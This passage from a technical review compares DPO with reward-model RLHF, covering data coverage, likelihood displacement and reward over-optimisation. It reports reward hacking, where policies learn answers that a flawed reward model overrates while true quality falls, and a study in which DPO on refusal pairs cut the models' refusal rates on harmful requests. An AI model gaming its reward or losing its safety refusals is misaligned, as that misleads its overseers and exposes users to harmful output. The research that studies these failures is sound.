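A model can also get better at ranking responses while getting worse at writing them during a single training run. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF kept improving while its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. A developer who used ranking accuracy to decide when to stop would have trained for too long. While the models were still close to the reference, however, DPO had higher win rates than GRPO with a reward model at a similar KL divergence.

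The comparisons on text so far don't show whether online methods do better because they use reinforcement learning or because they train on new answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from real users, used the same reward model to score all the answers, and tested the results on AlpacaEval. The original model's length-controlled win rate was 27.3%. DPO on answers the model had written before training raised it to 53.2%, and GRPO, which used new answers at every step, raised it to 75.2%. DPO reached 83.1% when it also used new answers at every step, and 81.6% when the model writing those answers was updated only every ten steps.

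In that experiment, most of the difference between ordinary DPO and GRPO came from whether the answers were old or new, not from the choice of loss. However, the prompts changed less than they would in a move from Reddit to news, and the DPO runs with new answers still relied on an explicit reward model to label them.

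## When the model's own answers differ from those in the preference data

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO worked much better when trained on new answers than on old ones. One explanation is coverage, which is how fully the answers in the preference data represent those the trained model may give. DPO and an explicit reward model learn from the same recorded answers, so poor coverage can harm both, though in different ways.

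### Where the lost probability goes

In the first worked example, training raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 5. If training had instead lowered them by 2 and 9 respectively, with β still at 0.1, the implicit rewards would be −0.2 and −0.9. The margin would again be 0.7, so the loss would be the same.

The resulting models behave very differently. Suppose the reference model gave the chosen answer a probability of 10% and the rejected one 20%, leaving 70% for all other answers. In the first example, the chosen answer rises to 74% and the other answers fall to 26%. In the second, the chosen answer falls to 1.4%, the rejected one almost disappears, and the other answers rise to 98.6%. Nobody has judged those other answers, and the loss is the same whether they are excellent or dangerous.

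A real answer may be hundreds of tokens long, so any single answer has a tiny probability, and training lowers it by a negligible amount. The reduction still matters because the model uses the same parameters for every answer, so making one less probable also changes the probabilities of many others.

In reward-model RLHF, the reward model's scores and the KL penalty both limit such changes, because both apply to answers the policy has just written. In DPO, β comes from the same penalty but acts only through the answers in the preference data.

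*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. A reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and a third answer zero. The only preference pair favours the first answer over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% and the third 90% fits the data perfectly. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

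Real language models never give a text exactly zero probability, and the example shows only what the loss permits. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the preference data from 11% to 23%. The explicit reward model also overrated some missing answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

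### How much coverage each method needs

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) expresses this difference as two coverage conditions. Both concern the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), which is the probability of answer y to prompt x under some policy π, divided by its probability under the reference model. The analysis assumes that the reference model also generated the answers in the preference data.

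- **Global coverage** requires one constant, C_global, to bound this ratio for every possible policy, prompt and answer.
- **Local coverage** requires a bound, C_local, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Suppose each method learns a reward whose average squared error on the reference model's answers is ε. Song and colleagues prove that DPO then falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C_global · √ε. For reward-model RLHF, the bound is proportional to C_local · √ε, and C_local is never larger than C_global. They also prove that without global coverage, a DPO policy can fit the recorded answers closely and still do arbitrarily badly on the KL-penalised objective.

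The proof again uses three answers, of which the reference model covers two. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of both covered answers by 0.05. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the error does not change the DPO loss. But with β at 0.1, each covered answer has only exp(−0.5), or 61%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 39% goes to the third answer.

Reward-model RLHF avoids this outcome if the learned reward always lies between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping the scores. The reference model has no KL penalty, so the trained policy's reward must exceed the reference model's by at least the trained policy's penalty. The difference in reward is at most 2R and the penalty is β times the KL divergence, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β.

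This guarantee is weak at typical settings. With rewards between −5 and 5 and β at 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of up to 100, whereas the DPO models in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments reached only 45 and 69. A policy with a modest KL divergence can also make a rare answer vastly more probable, so C_local may be large. Global coverage technically always holds for a real language model, because every text has some probability. But if the reference model writes an answer once in a trillion attempts, C_global is at least a trillion and the bound is too loose to be useful. The theory explains how DPO can fail on narrow data, but it does not predict how often this happens.

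Song and colleagues tested the explanation with HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on answers that the current model writes. HyPO needs no new labels or reward model, but the model has to generate text during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO.

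The penalty on the model's own answers therefore accounts for part of DPO's weakness, but not all of it, because PPO still had a higher win rate on the summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward may also generalise better.

### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for DPO's tendency to make chosen answers less probable. To find out which answers become more probable instead, they used DPO to train three models on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

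Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point. This was harmless, because the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Earlier work had attributed such falls in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples. None of these can be the whole cause, since the falls occurred with a single training prompt and one-token answers.

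The cause is how training changes the model's internal representation of the prompt. The earlier analysis of reliance on particular words held this representation fixed and trained the final layer. Here it helps to hold the final layer fixed and train the representation. A DPO step then moves the representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose each list has two numbers, and the first measures agreement. Let "Yes" be (1, 1), "No" be (−1, 1) and "Never", a stronger refusal, be (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 0), which points towards agreement. A step in this direction changes the raw scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as it should given the label, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

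For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's representations, which they call the CHES score. If H₊ is the sum of the representations at each token of the chosen answer and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer, the score is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊.

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

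The same mechanism can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each harmful request in a set, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates dropped similarly on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training pushed the model away from one refusal without comparing it with a harmful answer.

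The models had written these answers themselves, so starting with on-policy data does not guarantee coverage. Sampling again during training would probably have helped, since the model would have produced harmful answers that a judge could mark as rejected.

Razin and colleagues avoided the drop by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. This filtering requires no new labels and only one pass of the model over the data, but it discards most of the labels already collected. Adding ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. It may also reduce accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, since a variant with such a term lost more accuracy on them than most in the comparison of DPO variants described earlier.

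Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different diagnosis. If the rejected answer is 100 times less probable than the chosen one, a small change in its probability affects the DPO loss 100 times as much as the same change in the chosen answer's probability. They argue that this imbalance makes DPO concentrate on suppressing rejected answers and so overestimate unfamiliar ones. They reweight the loss to correct it. The imbalance exists only for gradients with respect to probabilities, because the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. Their analysis also assumes that training on one answer barely affects the raw scores of others, so it leaves out the similarity between answers that Razin and colleagues identify as the cause.

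A fall in the chosen answer's probability can also be desirable. If the best possible answer is missing from the data, the model has to shift probability to it from both recorded answers. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, start with equal probability, and only the first two appear in the data. If the model learns the underlying pattern correctly and β is 1, the optimal policy gives the third answer a probability of 98.9% and the second, chosen answer 1.1%.

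In simulations of this kind with 100 answers, Song and colleagues found that both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the preference data, while the recorded chosen answers lost probability. When they removed the shared features that let the model generalise, DPO raised the probability of unseen answers whether or not they were good. A fall in the chosen answers' probability is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, because its effect depends on whether what the model learned from the recorded pairs also holds for the answers that gain probability.

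### Changing the starting model

Xu and colleagues also tested how much worse each method performs when the starting model's answers differ greatly from those in the preference data. For coding, they used Code Llama with 13 billion parameters and APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. For safety, they used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. For each task, one starting model had extra fine-tuning that made its answers more like those in the preference data.

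| Measure | Starting model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems solved within five attempts | Pre-trained only | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| | Fine-tuned on coding solutions | 12.8% | 15.1% |
| Share of safe answers | Fine-tuned on general instructions | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| | Also fine-tuned on safe answers | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| Helpfulness score | Fine-tuned on general instructions | −4.19 | 1.69 |
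| | Also fine-tuned on safe answers | −1.62 | 4.47 |

Starting from the model closer to the preference data changed DPO's coding and safety results a lot but PPO's only a little. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to distribution shift. That fairly summarises these two measures, but several details limit what it shows about preference learning.

In the coding test, PPO's reward came from running the programs, not from a learned reward model, which could have misjudged unfamiliar answers. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can recover from a poor starting point when the reward is accurate, but not that RLHF with a learned reward model can do the same.

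DPO's improvement on coding also came almost entirely from the fine-tuning, since Xu and colleagues' results by difficulty imply that the fine-tuned model already solved about 12.7% of the problems before any preference training. DPO failed with the pre-trained model even though that model could solve some problems when given a few examples. On a harder set of competition problems, a fine-tuned model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2%, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO on recorded programs reduced it to zero, and the model began to write meaningless fragments of code. The theory of coverage would predict this failure in the worst case.

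In the safety test, PPO already scored 99.5% and had almost no room to improve. Its helpfulness score rose by 2.78 points when the starting model was closer to the preference data, slightly more than DPO's 2.57. By that measure, PPO was just as sensitive to the starting model as DPO. This part of the experiment used a learned reward, so it is more relevant to how each method handles human preferences.

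Narrower preference data also harmed both methods. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one part of HH-RLHF, PPO's score on an outside reward model fell from 0.718 to 0.602, and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544. The fine-tuned model without preference training scored 0.532, so PPO lost about 62% of its gain over that model and DPO lost about 86%.

PPO's results also depended on careful tuning. With a small batch size, PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised the rate to 44.4%. One of those changes slowly updated the reference model towards the policy, whereas the theoretical arguments rely on a fixed reference model.

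These experiments from 2024 used models far weaker than current ones. The later finding that DPO on new answers could outperform GRPO weakens the claim that PPO is generally better. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO does badly when the recorded answers are far from the model's own, and the evidence for this has held up better. With iterative DPO and labels from a learned reward, 99.9% of answers were safe, but helpfulness stayed low.

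### Over-optimisation in both methods

In RLHF, the reward model scores some of the policy's new answers too highly, and training makes those answers more common. The measured reward keeps rising while answer quality levels off or falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

People's judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of such an experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the preference pairs, a second reward model learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised against the second model while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

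gold score = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL.

Here KL is the divergence between the policy and its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. The score rises, peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, and then falls. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and has fallen back to its starting value by 148.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty can prevent the later decline by limiting how far the policy moves, much as early stopping does. This qualifies the advantage that Song and colleagues attribute to the penalty. Staying close to the reference model protects the policy from the reward model's worst errors but does not make the scores more accurate.

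More preference data makes the scores more accurate, so Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add the amount of data to the scaling law in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. However, they optimised by picking the best of several answers or by reweighting the reference model's probabilities, which avoids the instabilities of PPO.

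Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and compared DPO with two related direct methods. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, and SLiC stops trying to widen the margin once it is large enough.

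With all three methods, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries more often at first, then less often, as the models moved further from the reference model. When β was low, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO was the least affected. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the fit does not show that the two methods fail for the same reason.

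In reward-model RLHF, the policy learns to produce new answers that the reward model scores too highly. In DPO, many policies fit the recorded pairs, and longer training can move the model from a good policy to a bad one while the loss keeps falling. Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between a model's DPO loss and its win rate.

They also found that as the chosen answers lost probability, win rates first rose and then fell. Some loss of probability is expected if the reference model was already trained on the chosen answers, because those answers are then typical of it, and any policy that moves away from the reference model makes them less probable on average.

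Weaker models relied more on answer length. On held-out prompts, length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger models. Penalising length changed the pattern of over-optimisation but did not remove it, so length was only one of the features the models exploited.

### Renewing the signal during training

The most direct remedy is to collect new preference labels on the current model's answers throughout training. These labels correct the reward on the kinds of answers the model now gives. Each round adds to the cost, because developers have to generate the answers and pay someone to compare them.

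Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, measured how quickly a reward model becomes unreliable without new labels. They used four artificial tasks with known rewards, such as including as many words as possible from a list. They trained a reward model on 50,000 preferences, then used it to label freshly sampled answers for DPO. On some tasks, it agreed with the true reward only about 50% of the time at some points in training, no better than chance. Even so, in all four tasks, DPO on the newly labelled answers ended with a higher true reward than DPO on the original 50,000 pairs.

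Their method, D2PO, reduces the number of new labels by updating a separate scorer, called the discriminator, alongside the policy:

1. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. The discriminator labels one as better, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair.
3. At intervals, a person or other trusted judge labels a small selection of recent pairs. These can be random or the ones on which the discriminator's scores are closest.
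4. The discriminator and the policy both train on these trusted labels.

The discriminator is trained only on the trusted labels, so it does not learn from its own mistakes. The artificial tasks used 1,000 to 4,000 new trusted labels and 16,000 to 64,000 labels from the discriminator. The discriminator stayed more accurate than the fixed reward model and sometimes improved during training. In the word-list task, D2PO needed about 100 new trusted labels to match the reward that DPO reached with about 300 trusted labels and no discriminator. The advantage was unclear in a task on mathematical expressions.

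Singhal and colleagues also tested D2PO on chat, using a 7-billion-parameter model and labels from GPT-4. The 500 new labels for a run cost $60, and at that price labelling 64,000 pairs would have cost nearly $7,700. D2PO reached a higher reward than the alternatives within the small budget, but it did not consistently improve results on AlpacaEval. It needs fewer labels but still requires most of the computation of online training, since the policy must keep generating answers and the discriminator takes up memory and needs its own updates.

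*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that adapts the reward model without new labels. DIAL takes labelled pairs from one source and unlabelled answers from another, and trains the reward model to represent both similarly. An additional output layer, the critic, estimates the distance between the two sets of representations. Training adjusts the rest of the network to reduce that distance and to rank the labelled pairs correctly. If the two sets overlap, a boundary between good and bad answers in the first should also work in the second.

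Wu and Choudhury use DIAL during RLHF by treating the original preference pairs as the labelled source data. After each round of PPO, they sample answers from the updated policy and adapt the reward model to them before the next round. They tested this on questions that sound dangerous, some of which the model should help with and some of which it should refuse. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions.

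DIAL needs only the original labels, and it could reuse the answers that PPO already generates. The extra computation comes from retraining the reward model and its critic every round. The reward model and critic have opposing objectives, and Wu and Choudhury warn that such training can be unstable.

DIAL may also work less well as the policy improves. It makes the representations of new answers resemble those of the labelled answers, half of which were rejected. If the policy now writes mostly good answers, this matching could push some of them towards the representation of rejected ones. Wu and Choudhury's guarantee assumes that the same true reward applies to old and new answers. DIAL can therefore help with a response shift, but without new labels it cannot detect that people's preferences have changed.

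## Two theories of why a separate reward model helps

Ordinary reward-model RLHF trains a reward model only on the preference pairs that DPO would use, then uses it to score the policy's new answers. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, passing the pairs through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. It is therefore puzzling that reward-model RLHF often produces a better policy than DPO.

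Swamy and colleagues argue that a model that judges responses well is easier to learn than one that writes them well. Shi and colleagues argue that whether a separate reward model works better than direct preference optimisation depends on what each network can represent and how many preference pairs are available.

### The advantage in a controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues begin by proving that reward-model RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same functions. Reward-model RLHF first finds the reward that best fits the preference pairs, then finds the policy closest to the ideal one for that reward. If the policy can match the ideal exactly, the second step ends at the same policy that DPO finds directly.

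They then tested whether the two routes also match in practice, using summaries of Reddit posts and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the DPO loss for both routes to rule out differences between training algorithms. In the first route, they trained a model directly on the human-labelled pairs. In the second, they trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair for DPO. The experiment therefore tests a separate reward model combined with newly written answers, but not PPO. The policy wrote all its summaries before DPO training began, so they did not reflect its later changes.

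When both methods used the same number of training steps, GPT-4o judged the summaries from the method with a reward model to be better. That method also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, by more than a second pass over the original pairs did. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data.

They considered several explanations before proposing their own:

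- **More training examples.** Extra examples might make a good policy easier to find, even if they contain no new information. But adding new prompts, which nearly tripled the number of examples, barely changed the win rate.
- **A better KL penalty.** Both routes used the same form of penalty, so it cannot explain the whole gap. This agrees with the HyPO experiments, where a penalty on new answers recovered only part of DPO's shortfall.
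- **More varied data.** Reward models might make better use of comparisons between many different models. The researchers replaced the human data with summaries from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o. Training on newly scored summaries then only matched ordinary DPO when it started from the fine-tuned model, but it still improved a model that had already been through DPO.
- **Better generalisation.** The explicit reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. This describes the advantage without explaining where it comes from.

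Shi and colleagues cite the single-model experiment as evidence that online DPO adds little to DPO. This claim fits the runs that started from the fine-tuned model, but not the improvement after ordinary DPO.

### Judging as the easier task

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour has four steps:

1. For many tasks, a simple function can tell good answers from bad ones, while a policy that writes good answers has to be more complex.
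2. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complex ones.
3. A reward model fitted to a limited number of pairs is therefore likely to find a simple judge that works well.
4. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple judge, whereas DPO searches among all the policies its network can represent.

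A maze illustrates the first step. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction to produce one.

This account is compatible with the data processing inequality, which limits what an ideal learner could extract from the pairs. A real network extracts less than that limit, and it may extract more in two easy steps than in one hard one. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, if reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for the simple judge, it produces the policy DPO would choose if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple judges. They know of no other practical way to impose that restriction.

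A policy needs more than a judge because it writes one token at a time. To choose an opening, it must take account of how the answer is likely to continue. With a KL penalty, the value of an opening is

value = β · log( average of exp( final reward / β ) ),

where the average runs over the ways the reference model would finish the answer. Suppose β is 1, a good ending earns a reward of 2 and a bad ending earns 0. If the reference model finishes opening A well half the time and opening B well a tenth of the time, their values are 1.43 and 0.49. The best policy therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.6. A judge of complete answers needs to know only that good endings are worth 2 more than bad ones. DPO has to build the values of the openings into the model's token probabilities, and those values depend on the reference model as well as on people's preferences.

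### Removing the difference between judging and writing

If this theory is right, the advantage of a separate reward model should disappear when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

They first made the writing task easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Here, a round of training with the reward model improved on ordinary DPO by only about 1 point.

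They then made judging harder by replacing the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. A perfect judge would need the human summary of every post, and anyone who had it could copy it. The reward model brought no improvement, even though a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, which shows that the model could still improve.

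Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the training pairs cover a larger share of them, and this better coverage could also remove the gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have learned very little, because the words used in the human summary can't be determined from the post, and an inaccurate reward model would not help the policy under any theory.

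Further evidence comes from Swamy and colleagues, who used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries takes little model capacity.

Mathematics may be different. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters using language models as judges. A judge with 32 billion parameters improved the policy, while a judge of the policy's own size did not. The small judge had gained almost nothing from its own training, which shows that learning to judge can be hard, particularly when checking a solution requires much of the skill needed to write one. The study therefore does not show whether an accurate judge of that size would have helped.

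*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that, on open-ended tasks, choosing the better of two answers gave a win rate above 50%, and that the win rate rose with the number of candidates. Models can therefore recognise answers better than the ones they typically write. This supports the idea that judging is easier than writing, but it does not measure how many preference pairs a judge needs to learn from.

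### Objections to the theory

Swamy and colleagues also use their theory to explain why DPO's implicit reward ranks held-out answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. They argue that DPO has to learn a more complex function. But the DPO model that Razin and colleagues trained on Hamiltonian cycles ranked them almost perfectly, even though it couldn't write one. Reliance on particular words is therefore a better-supported explanation.

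The theory can still apply to the policies that the two routes produce. If a model ranks answers well but writes bad ones, searching further for good answers could help. Reinforcement learning can do this only if the policy sometimes writes a good answer for the reward model to score highly. A policy that never wrote a valid cycle would get no useful signal even from a perfect reward model.

*Ultra-DPO* offers a rival account, in which DPO and reward-model RLHF differ mainly in their labels. DPO learns from real labels on old answers, while reward-model RLHF learns from estimated labels on new ones. The proposed method combines the two without a separate reward model by adding a term to the DPO objective, in which the policy generates new answers and scores them with its own implicit reward. This method outperformed DPO, PPO and GRPO across several benchmarks.

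This suggests that new answers can help even without a simpler judge, which Swamy and colleagues' theory does not predict. The added term mainly raises the probability of answers that have already become more likely, so it may work by strengthening what DPO has learned. Swamy and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they used a DPO model's implicit reward to choose among its own summaries. This raised the win rate, though an explicit reward model chose better.

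### When one of the networks is too limited

Shi and colleagues first compare reward-model RLHF with ordinary DPO assuming unlimited preference pairs and perfect training, so any difference between the two methods must come from what the networks can represent. They measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty. The table shows how the methods compare.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimal policy | Better route |
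|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both networks have the same limits | Equal |
| No | No, and one network is more expressive | Either |

One of their examples shows how a limited policy can hold DPO back. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are good, each with a true reward of 12, and C is bad, with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 1. The policy can only produce distributions in which the log-probabilities of A and B differ by at most 4 and C's is halfway between them.

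An accurate reward model gives A and B equally high scores. The policy cannot favour both, so reinforcement learning trains it to favour one. If that is A, the policy writes A 87% of the time and C 12%. The average reward is then 10.6, or 9.9 after the KL penalty.

DPO trains on all the comparisons at once. Comparisons of A with C push A's probability up, which in this policy also pushes B's down. Comparisons of B with C have an equal and opposite effect, and comparisons of A with B favour equal probabilities. These effects cancel, so the policy stays at the reference model, with an average reward of 8. Online DPO ends at the same point, even with true labels and a sampling method designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

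Now suppose the policy has no such limit, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best-fitting reward gives all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning cannot improve the policy. A policy trained with DPO writes A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C.

If the two networks have the same limits, the two routes give equal results, but online DPO can do better than both. This version of online DPO uses true preference labels on new answers, which the other methods lack. In the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, a reward model labelled the new answers, so the two findings are about different kinds of online training.

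*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reports a more serious failure. When the policy is too limited, DPO can leave the model with a lower expected reward than it started with, even with unlimited data and perfect training. The outcome depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. In the three-answer example, comparing A with C more often than B with C would push DPO towards A. Good coverage does not prevent this, because the failure comes from how DPO trades off comparisons that the policy cannot fit all at once.

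Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse when both were limited, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

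These results agree with the theory, but the test with a limited policy gave RLHF an advantage, because RLHF used the true reward instead of learning one from preference pairs. Shi and colleagues suggest that reward quality also explains some earlier disagreements. PPO did well in the coding tests by Xu and colleagues, where running the programs gave an accurate reward. PPO lost to DPO in a test by Rafailov and colleagues, where the reward model was built on GPT-2 Large.

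### When preference pairs are scarce

Shi and colleagues then consider networks that can represent everything they need to but are trained on a limited number of preference pairs. Suppose an answer has d measurable features and people's preferences depend on only k of them. Such a reward is called sparse, and a learning method that assumes sparsity can ignore most of the features.

DPO cannot use this in the same way because its target includes the value of what the reference model is likely to write next, as in the example of the two openings. That value can depend on all d features, even when the reward depends on only a few.

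Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between the true and learned reward margins on the training pairs. With n pairs, DPO's error is of order d/n, while reward learning can reach an error of order k log d / n. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants:

- **DPO:** 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1
- **Reward learning:** 10 × ln(1,000) / 10,000 ≈ 0.007

The second figure is about 14 times smaller, although the unknown constants could change that ratio. The advantage also depends on how sparse the reward is. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of their features, rather than the 1% assumed here. At those levels, the error for reward learning would be 0.03 to 0.05, only two to three times smaller than DPO's.

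The proof that DPO's error cannot be smaller than order d/n also requires at least about d² pairs, which is a million in this example. The example has only 10,000, so the theorem does not rule out a smaller error for DPO.

The faster rate for reward learning also requires a method that limits the reward to k features. Trying every set of 10 features out of 1,000 would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. A practical alternative, which penalises large weights, has a guaranteed error of order √(k log d / n), or about 0.08 in this example. This is hardly better than DPO's 0.1, and with more than roughly 14,500 pairs the guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The practical method therefore has no proven advantage in the range where the lower bound for DPO applies.

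The setting is also artificial. Every answer in the training data has two tokens, and the second repeats the first. The learner already knows the correct weights for the second token, and Shi and colleagues chose the features so that DPO's target would not be sparse. They say the theorem does not directly extend to three or more tokens. The theorem proves that DPO can need more data than reward learning, but it does not estimate the difference for a real language model.

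Their experiment with GPT-2 Large is more relevant to practice, because it used ordinary reward-model training. They trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs about helpfulness or safety. The explicit reward model was more accurate, and its advantage was larger with fewer pairs. This agrees with the large gap that Razin and colleagues found with 2,000 chat pairs, though reliance on particular words could also produce this pattern.

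### Predictions for changing conditions

Neither theory was developed to explain all three kinds of change considered here, so most of the following predictions are inferences.

The theory of Swamy and colleagues suggests that a simple judge should carry over to new prompts more easily than a complex policy. The benefit should be greatest when developers include the new prompts in the reinforcement learning step, which does not require labels for them. The experiment with extra prompts does not test this well, because those prompts were also Reddit posts. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage for tasks that require long-range planning, such as long conversations and work by agents.

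Under Shi and colleagues' theory, neither direct preference optimisation nor training a separate reward model is better in general when the prompts shift. If the policy is more limited than the reward model, an accurate reward model can help the policy use its capacity on the new prompts. If the reward model is more limited, it may fit the old prompts at the expense of the new ones and pass the resulting errors on to the policy.

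Under a response shift, Swamy and colleagues expect a reward model that is more accurate on familiar answers to be more accurate on new ones too, as it was when they chose among new summaries. The theory of Shi and colleagues implies that this holds only if the reward model can represent the true reward and the preference pairs cover the new answers well enough. Otherwise, the reward model's advantage could shrink as the policy moves away from the old answers, and true labels on new answers would become more valuable.

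Both theories assume that preferences stay fixed, so they apply to preference drift only once new labels arrive. Swamy and colleagues' theory then suggests that a reward model should need fewer of those labels than DPO if the new preference is also simple to judge. The policy would still need further training against the updated reward model.

The sparse-reward theory makes a narrower prediction. In one step of the proof, a learner starts from known weights and has to find k changes. Its error is again of order k log d / n, so a reward model that already fits the old preferences could learn a change in a few features from relatively few labels. In the two-token setting, DPO could do the same if only the value of the first token changed, because the complicated part of its target would stay the same. If the value of the second token also changed, DPO's target could change in almost every feature.

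Adding more preference pairs is the clearest way to tell the theories apart. Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage of a separate reward model will eventually disappear, because DPO would learn everything it needs from enough pairs. Shi and colleagues predict the same when the policy model can represent the optimal policy. When it can't and the reward model is accurate, they predict that the advantage can persist however many pairs are added, and that a larger policy model should reduce it.

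An experiment could therefore use a known reward, pairs that cover the possible answers well, and policies of several sizes. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points does not show which theory is right, because the full dataset had only about 93,000 pairs. The gap also appeared at different model sizes, which is some evidence that limited capacity is not the main cause, but the largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters.

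## Preferences that change over time

People change their minds, and a model trained on their old labels does not change with them.

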